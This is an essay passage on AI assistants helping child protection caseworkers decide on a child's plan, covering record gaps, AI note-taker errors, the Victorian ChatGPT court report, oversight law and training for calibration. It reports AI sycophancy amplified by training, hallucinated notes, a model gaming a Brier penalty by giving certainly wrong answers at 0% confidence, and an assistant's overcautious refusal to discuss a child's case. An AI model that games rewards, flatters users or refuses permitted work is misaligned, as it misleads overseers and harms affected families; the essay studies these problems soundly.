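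Finally, files often omit who made a claim, when, and how they knew. In Sara's case, the authorities relied on her father's word that he had completed the programme for abusers. An entry such as "Father has completed programme" would hide the source of the claim, while "Father says he has completed programme; no confirmation from provider" would prompt somebody to check. For every claim that supports the plan for Mia, the assistant should give a source and date or say that it can't find them.

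### Errors and gaps in AI-written records

AI note-takers can reduce some of these gaps and create others. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI research body, published a study in February 2026 based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland who used the tools. Several had found invented text in their records. One tool's notes included signs of suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any. The social worker removed the claim before it reached the council's system, the researcher Oliver Bruff explains in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

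Other errors erased what people had said. When one child talked about parents fighting, the tool produced words such as "fishfingers or flies or trees", according to the charity CARE (2026). Another record mentioned the weather or a pet but left out the intense arguments between parents that were distressing a child. Someone reading these records later might have no idea what the children had said.

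Some social workers checked every line against their memory of the conversation and saved no time, while others read a document for two minutes and pasted it into the system. None said that errors remained in their own records, but some worried about errors in their colleagues' records. Nobody knows how common the errors are, because councils have mostly measured how much time the tools save.

Some distortions are also hard to spot by reading. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, points out that a social worker may notice an invented fact more easily than a slight but persistent gender bias. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised care notes. If an assistant played down the health problems of Mia's mother, the caseworker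 might not realise how much support the mother would need after a return.

AI-written notes should be compared with the notes people write, which also have gaps. Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, accepts that a carefully used tool might match or beat the notes of an overstretched social worker. Medicine offers some evidence for this. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis* reports a study of notes from 20,302 adults' annual check-ups, in which AI-written notes were more likely than others to record psychiatric symptoms. The study also linked AI-written notes to less diagnosis and treatment, so a fuller record doesn't guarantee that anybody acts on it.

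If an AI-written note contains a serious claim that appears nowhere else, the assistant should neither repeat it as fact nor dismiss it. It could say, "The AI-written note from 14 May says that Mia's mother described suicidal thoughts. Nothing else in the file mentions this. Do you remember her saying it? If you aren't sure, could you check with her today?"

An assistant can also miss a gap because it mistakes irrelevant text for evidence. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Canadian child welfare agency. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on an agency's own computers, which keeps families' data private. The model labelled 6,031 notes from 100 cases by whether each showed work towards an activity in the family's plan, such as attending treatment. A researcher labelled the same notes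 by hand. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between the two sets of labels, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Length of case | Agreement (kappa) | Irrelevant notes the model counted | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146 to 232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233 to 387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388 to 840 days | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

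The model missed about the same share of relevant notes in long cases as in short ones, but in long cases it counted many more irrelevant notes as relevant. If the plan required a family to strengthen its support system, the model tended to accept any note about support. Longer cases also involved new problems that the plan did not cover, and the model often counted notes about these as progress. A caseworker who relied on it might think the file held a lot of evidence about a goal that nobody had worked on for months.

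Some of the errors came from the set-up. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so the model couldn't always tell which parent a note described. It also missed a note about a psychiatric admission because it didn't recognize the hospital's abbreviation. A larger, newer model would probably avoid many of these mistakes. But some notes were hard for people to classify too. In one case the plan called for a mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly done the mediating herself. The researchers had to ask colleagues at the agency whether that counted.

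The notes also show how an assistant could overlook a family's strengths. Building a support network was a distinct theme in the families' plans but not in the everyday notes, where mentions of it were scattered among entries about parenting, visits and daycare. An assistant that looked for a heading on support might report that the family had no support.

### How rarely language models ask

Language models usually answer even when important information is obviously missing. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases.

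They then built a test called VagueBench by removing information from complete requests. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". In a milder version, they obscured only the user's goal. The table shows how often models from three leading companies asked a question before answering.

| Model | Only the goal was unclear | Details were missing too |
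|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Larger models did not consistently ask more questions than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that companies' training methods discourage questions by rewarding direct answers. If they are right, a more capable model won't necessarily ask more, though different training could help.

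Models can often detect a problem without mentioning it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models identified well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when simply asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even those that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

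When the models also received relevant Wikipedia passages, they answered more accurately but asked even fewer questions. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. Mia's caseworker could create the same problem by pasting in the whole file, since the assistant may treat 300 pages about a family as enough to choose a plan.

The ten models are old now, and trivia is very different from social work. A more basic difference is that the missing information in both studies was what the user meant, and in VagueBench a simulated user always supplied it when the model asked the right question. Mia's caseworker knows what she means but doesn't know whether the father could look after Mia, so asking her more questions won't settle it. The assistant also has to work out who would know.

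As a simple precaution, the caseworker could ask a separate question before requesting a comparison of the plans: "What would you need to know about this family that isn't in the file, and who could tell us?" An agency could build this step into its software. Su and Cardie's results suggest that a direct question brings out uncertainties that a model's answer would otherwise omit, although nobody has tested this on family files. The same models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of the gaps they listed would probably be trivial.

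### Which gaps are worth filling

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if someone finds out a missing fact first. In the earlier choice between return and severance, an unsafe return has a harm of 100, a needless severance has a harm of 60, and there is a 30% chance that a return is unsafe. Return has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and severance has an expected harm of 0.7 × 60 = 42. If the caseworker has to decide today, she should choose return.

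Suppose a parenting assessor could watch Mia with her mother. The report would have a 40% chance of being unfavourable, which would raise the estimate to 60%, and a 60% chance of being favourable, which would lower it to 10%. These figures are rounded from the earlier example of a thorough assessment.

| Report | Chance of this report | Expected harm of return | Expected harm of severance | Better plan |
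|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 40% | 60 | 24 | Severance |
| Favourable | 60% | 10 | 54 | Return |

With the report, the caseworker can choose the better plan in each case. Her expected harm is

0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 10 = 15.6.

The assessment therefore cuts the expected harm from 30 units to 15.6, so it is worth waiting for if the delay causes less than 14.4 units of harm. If the assessor can report within the five weeks before the plan is due, the assessment causes no delay.

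A poor assessment is much less useful. A report based on a single one-hour visit, as in the earlier example, would move the estimate only to about 25% or 44%, and the expected harm would fall from 30 to roughly 27. Waiting two months for such a report could easily do more harm than good. The assistant should therefore ask what an assessment would involve before recommending a wait.

Some missing facts wouldn't change the decision. Suppose the caseworker could find out whether the mother's job is permanent, and the answer would move the estimate to either 25% or 35%. Both are below the 37.5% threshold for severance, so she would return Mia either way.

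Other facts matter because they could add an option. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the father's relatives could offer Mia a home with an expected harm of 10. That would be 20 units better than a return, so finding out is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4. This is less than the assessment's 14.4, but a phone call takes almost no time. If the assessment delayed the plan and this did 12 units of harm, the assessment's net value would be only 2.4, and the call would be the better use of the caseworker's time. She can also make the call while she waits to hear whether an assessor is available.

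These numbers are all guesses, and some depend on value judgments. If the caseworker thought a needless severance was as bad as an unsafe return, the assessment would be worth 8 units instead of 14.4. The assistant shouldn't tell her that an assessment is "worth 14.4", because that is falsely precise. The assistant can use the same reasoning without the numbers by considering which answers are plausible, whether any would change the plan, and how quickly someone could find the answer.

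In Mia's case, the assistant might tell the caseworker, "Three missing facts could change your plan. Nobody has asked the father or his relatives whether they could care for Mia, and you could start with a phone call today. Nobody has assessed Mia and her mother together, so I suggest asking whether an assessor could report before your deadline. I also can't tell from the file whether the grandmother is willing and well enough to raise Mia. I can list the smaller gaps too if you'd like."

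### Too many questions

A caseworker might reasonably object that an assistant trained to look for gaps will flag too many. Every family file is incomplete, and a list of 40 missing facts would make the three that matter hard to find. Zhang and colleagues found that simply telling a model to ask more questions has this effect. With that instruction, one model asked a question in response to between 38% and 47% of vague requests, up from about 2%. But it also did so for about 43% of requests that were already complete, up from about 2%, so its questions were almost useless as a sign that anything was missing.

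Training can reduce this problem. After it, the same model asked clarifying questions about roughly 90% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. An agency whose assistant lacks this training can get part of the benefit by limiting the assistant's first answer to the few gaps that could change the plan. The assistant should keep the full list available, because it may wrongly treat a gap as trivial, and the caseworker or her supervisor may recognise that it matters.

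Asking for the grandmother's medical records, the mother's messages and the father's employment history would fill many gaps, but each request intrudes on somebody's life. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to ask questions could collect personal information it doesn't need. If the assistant can't explain how a sensitive fact might change the plan, it shouldn't suggest that the caseworker look for it.

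The more serious objection is that flagging gaps gives agencies an excuse for delay. An agency that doesn't want to make a difficult decision can always order one more report, and Mia gets older while it waits. But many gaps take little time to fill. The report about Sara's bruise called for a response within 24 hours, which was long enough to phone the police and the school. In an emergency, the assistant should name the one or two checks that somebody can make immediately and leave the rest until the child is safe.

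If getting missing information would delay a decision, the assistant should say on what conditions it would wait and suggest a deadline so that the delay isn't indefinite: "I'd wait for the parenting assessment only if the assessor can give you a date. An unfavourable report would be a strong reason not to send Mia home, and a favourable one would support a return. If the report hasn't arrived by the agreed date, I suggest deciding with the information you have and telling the court that the assessment is missing."

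Sometimes the assistant should advise against looking further. If the caseworker has spoken to everyone who might care for Mia, has a recent assessment and knows how treatment is going, another report may only repeat what she knows. The assistant should then say, "I can't think of anything you could find out in the next few weeks that would change this plan."

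## Whether the assistant should recommend an outcome

An assistant can point out every important gap in Mia's file without answering the caseworker's question of whether to plan for a return or an adoption. Some people think it should stay out of such decisions altogether. Others would let it organise the evidence and test the caseworker's reasoning, as long as it doesn't recommend a plan. It could also recommend a plan with reasons and leave the caseworker free to reject it.

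### The Victorian court report

The best-documented case of a language model going wrong in child protection comes from Victoria, Australia. In about September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report that would inform the Children's Court's decision about a young child's longer-term protection. The parents were facing charges for sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already removed the child under interim orders.

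The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), later found that the report mentioned one of the child's dolls twice (*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, 2024). The first passage described how the father had used the doll for sexual purposes. The second counted it as a strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

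The worker did not notice the contradiction, and the team manager signed the report. About a week later, a lawyer for the department read it on the day of another hearing and thought the language was odd and the risk assessment inadequate. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The mistake did not change any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering personal information. The department could not check this, because its logs showed only who had visited the website. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names, partly because colleagues described a demonstration in which the worker did so.

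Senior staff then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. They often couldn't tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed, so the true number could be higher or lower. They judged that none of the other documents distorted the risk to a child as badly as the court report had. The department maintained that the report was an isolated incident.

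In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using tools like ChatGPT at work. The department also had to block a list of them, including Claude, Gemini and Copilot, until 5 November 2026. It is unclear whether the blocks have continued since then.

### Keeping the assistant out of the decision

OVIC argued that the risks in child protection were too great for an agency to manage with policies and guidance alone. The Victorian department couldn't supervise its staff's use of ChatGPT because it knew little about it. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, and when the department emailed them to ask for examples of safe use, ten replied.

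Banning the assistant from recommending an outcome would also prevent some harms that careful wording can't. Caseworkers wouldn't anchor on its recommendation, and parents wouldn't have to challenge reasoning that nobody in the courtroom can explain. Social Work England concluded that AI is not yet reliable at making decisions in children's services, which supports caution, although the regulator did not call for a ban.

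But refusing can harm the family too. Suppose Mia's caseworker asks about the two plans and the assistant replies, "I can help with letters and notes, but I can't discuss what should happen to a child." It would then not mention guardianship or the father nobody has interviewed. A ban can also lead caseworkers to consult an assistant secretly, because blocking a website on work computers doesn't stop them from using their own phones.

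The Victorian evidence is also three years old. A current model would probably be less likely to praise the parents for that doll, but serious errors still occur. Social workers have since found invented signs of suicidal thoughts in AI-written notes. OVIC based its ban on the limits of the tools and of the department's controls at the time, and was willing to reconsider if the department produced "the highest standards of verifiable evidence".

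### Organising the evidence without naming a plan

English courts take a similar approach to their own work. *AI in the family courts*, a commentary by the family lawyer julia507, reports that the judiciary's October 2025 guidance allows AI to help with summaries, drafts and research while people remain responsible for the substance. The commentary argues that AI is useful for translating, summarising and searching but fails when it replaces human judgement. A briefing by the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a British research body, is somewhat more open. It also considers how AI might assist professional decisions, according to Family Law's *Nuffield Family Justice Observatory updates briefing on the role of AI*.

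The main advantage of not recommending an outcome is that Mia's caseworker still makes the value judgement about which mistake would be worse. Unlike the assistant, she, her supervisor and the judge have legal authority to make that judgement. The assistant can still tell her that her draft relies on a four-month-old report, or ask why she has ruled out guardianship.

An assistant that only organises evidence can still determine the outcome. In the case examined by the Victorian investigation, the harm came from a description of the parents, which an assistant would still write if it were barred from recommending a plan. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the worker asked ChatGPT what should happen to the child.

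OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) asks agencies to take care with AI summaries, as well as recommendations, that significantly influence a decision. It covers tools that agencies buy and run inside their own systems, and it warns that some high-risk teams may have no appropriate use for them. In one of its invented examples, a woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department and asks for $20,000. An officer uses an AI tool to cut the complaint to two pages and sends only the summary to the department, which admits the conduct, calls it trivial and offers $1,000. The woman then reads the summary and finds that it played down the harm she had described.

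A summary of Mia's file could bias the caseworker against her mother by opening with the overdose and leaving the treatment programme to the last line. The caseworker might guess which plan the assistant favoured, but she would have no stated reasons to argue with. Listing the facts for and against every plan would help, though the assistant would still have to choose which facts to list.

### Recommending a plan

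The best argument for an open recommendation is that the caseworker can challenge it. If the assistant writes, "I favour guardianship because it keeps Mia with her grandmother and preserves her tie to her mother," the caseworker can reply that the grandmother has cancer. It is much harder for the caseworker to correct a preference that the assistant never states and that affects only the order of its paragraphs.

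An assistant can also do harm by staying silent. Suppose the caseworker writes in an adoption plan for the court that no relative can look after Mia. The assistant has read the whole file, which shows that nobody has asked the father's family. If its rules prevent it from saying that the evidence doesn't support the plan, it will help her make an unfounded claim to a judge.

The closest working example of this approach comes from Allegheny County, which investigates high-scoring reports by default unless a supervisor overrides that default. But an unnecessary visit does far less harm than a wrongful adoption. Neither the Victorian regulator nor the English judicial guidance supports letting a language model recommend an adoption.

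Nobody knows how often the assistant's recommended outcome would be right, and Trail's experiment with random scores suggests that a wrong recommendation could still sway experienced professionals.

The caseworker may also be less free to reject the advice than she seems, because she has a reason to follow it even if she doubts it. If she overrides a recommendation for adoption and Mia's mother relapses, the record will show that she ignored a warning. If she follows it and the adoption turns out to be a mistake, nobody may ever find out, and if someone does, she can say that the assistant agreed with her.

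A caseworker with a bias against mothers who have used drugs affects perhaps a few dozen families a year. An assistant with the same bias would affect families at every agency that used it, and the bias would be harder to notice because each caseworker would see only her own cases.

### Whether it is enough that a human decides

Agencies often answer these worries by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that rely on some version of this answer. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

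Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms fail because people are generally poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes and often make decisions worse when they override its advice, and because the policies still give officials a false sense of security. Agencies then adopt tools they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. *Humanwashing* (2026) extends this argument by adding that rules exempting systems with a human role encourage companies to claim that a person is involved without explaining what that person does.

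The Victorian report supports much of this critique, because it reached the court even though two people were responsible for checking it. But a third person caught the mistake, and Allegheny's hotline staff corrected many scores that were too low. Human oversight sometimes works, so it would be useful for an agency to learn what made it work in these cases.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight, and they apply easily to Mia's caseworker. She needs causal power, meaning that she can reject the assistant's advice and her agency will let that decision stand. She needs epistemic access, which includes the original documents and some understanding of how the assistant fails. She needs self-control, which requires enough time and energy to act on her own judgement. She also needs fitting intentions, so she must look for mistakes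 and not just support for a plan she has already chosen.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can become an illusion when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They propose dividing the work so that one person checks individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases, and someone else makes sure the organisation follows the law. In Mia's county, the caseworker could check what the assistant wrote about Mia, but only someone who saw hundreds of cases could notice that it recommended adoption more often for poor families.

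Before any caseworker uses the tool, Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. In a second stage, the public would review that justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Mia's county could not currently pass the first stage for an assistant that recommends adoptions, because the evidence on child protection tools comes mostly from hotline scores. It would have a better case for an assistant that finds dates and missing documents, since staff can check those against the file.

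### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. The Act also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Merely telling an overworked caseworker that she may always reject the system's output would not meet that standard.

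The duty probably doesn't cover an assistant like the one Mia's caseworker uses. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses but doesn't name child protection. One entry covers tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. That might include a tool that chooses which families get a parenting programme, but removing a child is hard to describe as granting or refusing a benefit. Another entry covers tools that help courts interpret facts and apply the law, but a caseworker is not a court. Classification also depends on a system's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a caseworker asks it about adoption. But an agency that adapts one for a listed use can take on the developer's duties.

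The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule does not cover a caseworker who reads the file and reasons for herself, but it might cover one who pastes in the assistant's recommendation for every family. In Britain, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".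 In adoption cases a judge makes the order, so a parent would struggle to show that the decision was fully automated.

None of these laws protects Mia's family, who live in an American county. Their main safeguard is the court hearing, where the parents' lawyers can question the caseworker about her plan.

### What the family can see and challenge

Mia's parents and grandmother have the most to lose from bad advice but never see the conversation in which the assistant gives it. Their lawyers won't think to question the caseworker about the assistant unless somebody tells them she used one. In the Victorian case, the department did tell the family, after discovering the privacy breach. Between them, the mother, the father and the child's carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed.

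Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, organisations will have to tell people when a listed system helped make a decision about them, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of its role. European and British data protection law already lets parents request the personal information an agency holds about them, which can include text an AI wrote. There are exceptions, such as when disclosure could seriously harm a child.

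Even a judge may not be able to work out what an AI contributed. In *M v F* (2026), a witness at an English family court hearing on disputed facts had used AI to help prepare a statement. The witness answered detailed questions about the process, but the judge still did not fully understand it and was careful about how much weight to give the evidence, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations (AI or otherwise)*. As julia507 points out, a court can't properly test a statement if nobody can explain how it came about.

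Original drafts can help show whether a statement is in the witness's own words. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a High Court case outside child protection, witnesses said they had written their own statements and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* reports that the court questioned whether the words were theirs and noted that the original drafts were missing.

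Mia's caseworker should therefore keep her questions to the assistant, the documents she gave it, its replies and her own first draft. If she tells the court in her plan that the grandmother "does not wish to become a guardian", the mother's lawyer could use these records to find out whether the grandmother said so or the assistant assumed it.

If the parents receive every exchange with the assistant, a caseworker may stop asking useful questions such as "Am I being unfair to the mother?" because she expects the mother's lawyer to read them. The exchanges could also reveal the address of a relative who is hiding from a violent parent. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to tell the family that the caseworker used an assistant and what for, correct any factual errors the family finds, and keep the full record so that a judge can decide what to disclose.

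AI can also help parents take part. In a 2026 care case about an eight-month-old's fractured skull, Judge Hesford used it to produce two easier versions of a judgment for parents with learning difficulties. One was in simpler language, and the other used bullet points and emoji, as The Transparency Project describes. The judge had already made the decision and used AI only to explain it. In another case, *D (a child)*, a mother without a lawyer relied on legal arguments from an AI. The Court of Appeal called this "entirely understandable", according to julia507, but insisted that everyone check that the cases they cite are real.

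Those checks matter for both sides. The title of the Family Court's judgment in *Re A, B, C, D* (2026), a care case brought by a council, mentions AI hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output. A court can easily look up a citation to see whether it is false, but an inaccurate description of a mother is harder to detect, and she may be the only person who knows it is wrong.

### What developers' rules say

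The companies that make general-purpose assistants publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, names human agency and harm minimisation among its core values. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its model Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and to be wary of promoting its own views. It also asks Claude to care about people who are affected by a conversation but are not giving it instructions, and to consider how severe and reversible a possible harm is and whether the people at risk have consented.

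These principles fit Mia's case well, since her parents have not consented to the assistant's involvement and an adoption is almost impossible to reverse. But they don't settle whether the assistant should recommend a plan. Respecting the caseworker's autonomy could mean leaving the choice to her or answering the question she asked. The agency she works for also has different interests from the mother's, and helping the caseworker write the most persuasive case for adoption may be unfair to the family. The assistant should describe the mother's progress as accurately as her overdose, even if the caseworker asks only about the overdose.

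### How the assistant could answer Mia's caseworker

The objections to recommendations apply most strongly to a choice between permanent plans, where an error may never be discovered and the answer depends on values. They are much weaker when the assistant is recommending the next step in a case. If it recommends phoning the father's sister and the call achieves nothing, the caseworker has lost ten minutes. The assistant can also say when the evidence doesn't support a plan, because the caseworker can check that claim against the file.

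Until researchers have tested recommendations on decisions like this one, the assistant should advise on next steps and say when the evidence doesn't support a plan, but leave the choice of a permanent plan to the people responsible for it. It could tell Mia's caseworker, "I don't think the file supports either plan yet. It doesn't show that Mia would be safe with her mother, and it doesn't show that adoption is necessary, because nobody has asked the grandmother about guardianship or spoken to the father's family. I recommend doing both this week. If several plans turn out to be safe, the choice will depend on how much weight you, your supervisor and the court give to a permanent home and to Mia's ties with her parents. I can set out what each plan would protect and risk."

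The caseworker may press the assistant by asking, "But what would you do?" Pretending to have no view would be misleading if the assistant's analysis clearly leaned one way. The assistant should first ask her to write down her own view, if she hasn't already, and then answer briefly: "From what I've read, I lean towards guardianship, mainly because I give a lot of weight to keeping Mia's legal tie to her mother. That's a value judgement, and you may reasonably disagree. I'm also assuming that Mia's grandmother is healthy and willing, which nobody has checked. I'd rather you didn't cite my view as evidence in the plan."

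## How the behaviour could be trained

An assistant that asks about Mia's father before comparing plans, and admits what it can't know, would often score badly under the usual methods for training language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it tasks, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual scores, called rewards, favour confident answers. Researchers have found ways to reward honest probabilities, useful questions and justified changes of mind, but have mostly tested these methods on trivia, maths and medical questions. No one appears to have published a study on training a language model to advise caseworkers on irreversible decisions.

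### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Many training tasks use an answer key that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam where students lose nothing by guessing. If an assistant is 30% sure of the date of Mia's next hearing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting it doesn't know earns zero. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

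The tests that developers use to compare finished models have the same flaw. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every factual question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini's accuracy was slightly higher.

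The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess about the hearing date with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the assistant should admit that it doesn't know. Guessing scores better only when the assistant is more than 75% sure. Developers could train an assistant with a high penalty for wrong statements that will go into a court report and a low one for wrong suggestions about which relatives to phone, which do little harm.

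### Why raters reward confidence and agreement

Advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so developers ask people which of two replies they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then use its scores to train the assistant.

People are poor judges of confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters noticed fewer errors in more assertive replies. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that raters did not favour emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", but were biased against expressions of doubt. Reward models can learn similar biases. All those tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence.

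People also like an assistant that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who used a deliberately objective assistant rated their trust in it at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version.

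The preference for agreement is weaker in the data that developers train on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

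But the collections differed sharply on users' mistaken claims about morals or relationships, probably the category closest to a caseworker's harsh judgement of a mother. Raters in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions carefully.

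Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that even a small preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken caseworker 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. If agreeing replies earn slightly more reward, light training might multiply those odds by 1.5, raising the rate to 27%. Under their formula, training with four times the pressure multiplies the odds by 1.5 four times, raising the rate to 56%. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to prevent any increase. In child protection, someone would first have to establish which of the caseworkers' views were mistaken.

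Using an AI to score the replies has the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI graders whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. An agency that asked its grader to reward "supportive" replies to caseworkers could get more agreement than it wanted.

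### Rewarding honest probabilities

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really hold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built it into a training method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. Its reward is

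R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second is a Brier penalty for misplaced confidence. This version of the Brier score counts only one of the two outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The model then earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p, and −q² with probability 1 − p. Averaging the two and simplifying gives

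expected reward = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by stating q = p, which makes the last term zero. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favours choosing the best answer. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
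| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the items, so the model often had to answer without all the facts it needed. The gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy averaged 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 points with RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% after ordinary training and 62.1% with RLCR). On six other sets of questions, which the model had not trained on, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 with RLCR. That is a large improvement, but the model was still badly calibrated on these unfamiliar questions.

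In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to improve on this by making the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. The reward falls if the model is much more confident in a right answer than in the reasoning behind it, or if it is confident in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. After training on maths, the gap on other subjects was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. Their method also lost less accuracy than RLCR.

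Small changes to the reward can have bad effects. When Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a model with the Brier penalty alone, without a reward for correct answers, its accuracy fell almost to zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). A model can avoid that penalty entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. When they kept the reward for correct answers but doubled the penalty, an attempt with honestly stated confidence had a negative expected reward whenever the model had under a 50% chance of being right. Its accuracy on the hardest of the questions with missing paragraphs fell from 21% to 10%. An assistant trained this way could learn to give up on the families that caseworkers find most difficult.

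These methods need questions with a right answer, such as "Will Mia's mother attend the next hearing?" The answer to "Should Mia be adopted?" depends partly on values, so RLCR could teach an assistant to make honest forecasts but not which plan to prefer.

### Rewarding questions that find missing facts

If a phone call would settle a question, suggesting the call is more useful to a caseworker than an honest estimate of 50%. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a model to ask for missing details before answering. They took complete questions, mostly in maths and medicine, and removed important details. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. A second model had a hidden list of the missing details, supplied them only if the first model asked, and scored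 each turn.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives a final answer before its last turn | −2 |
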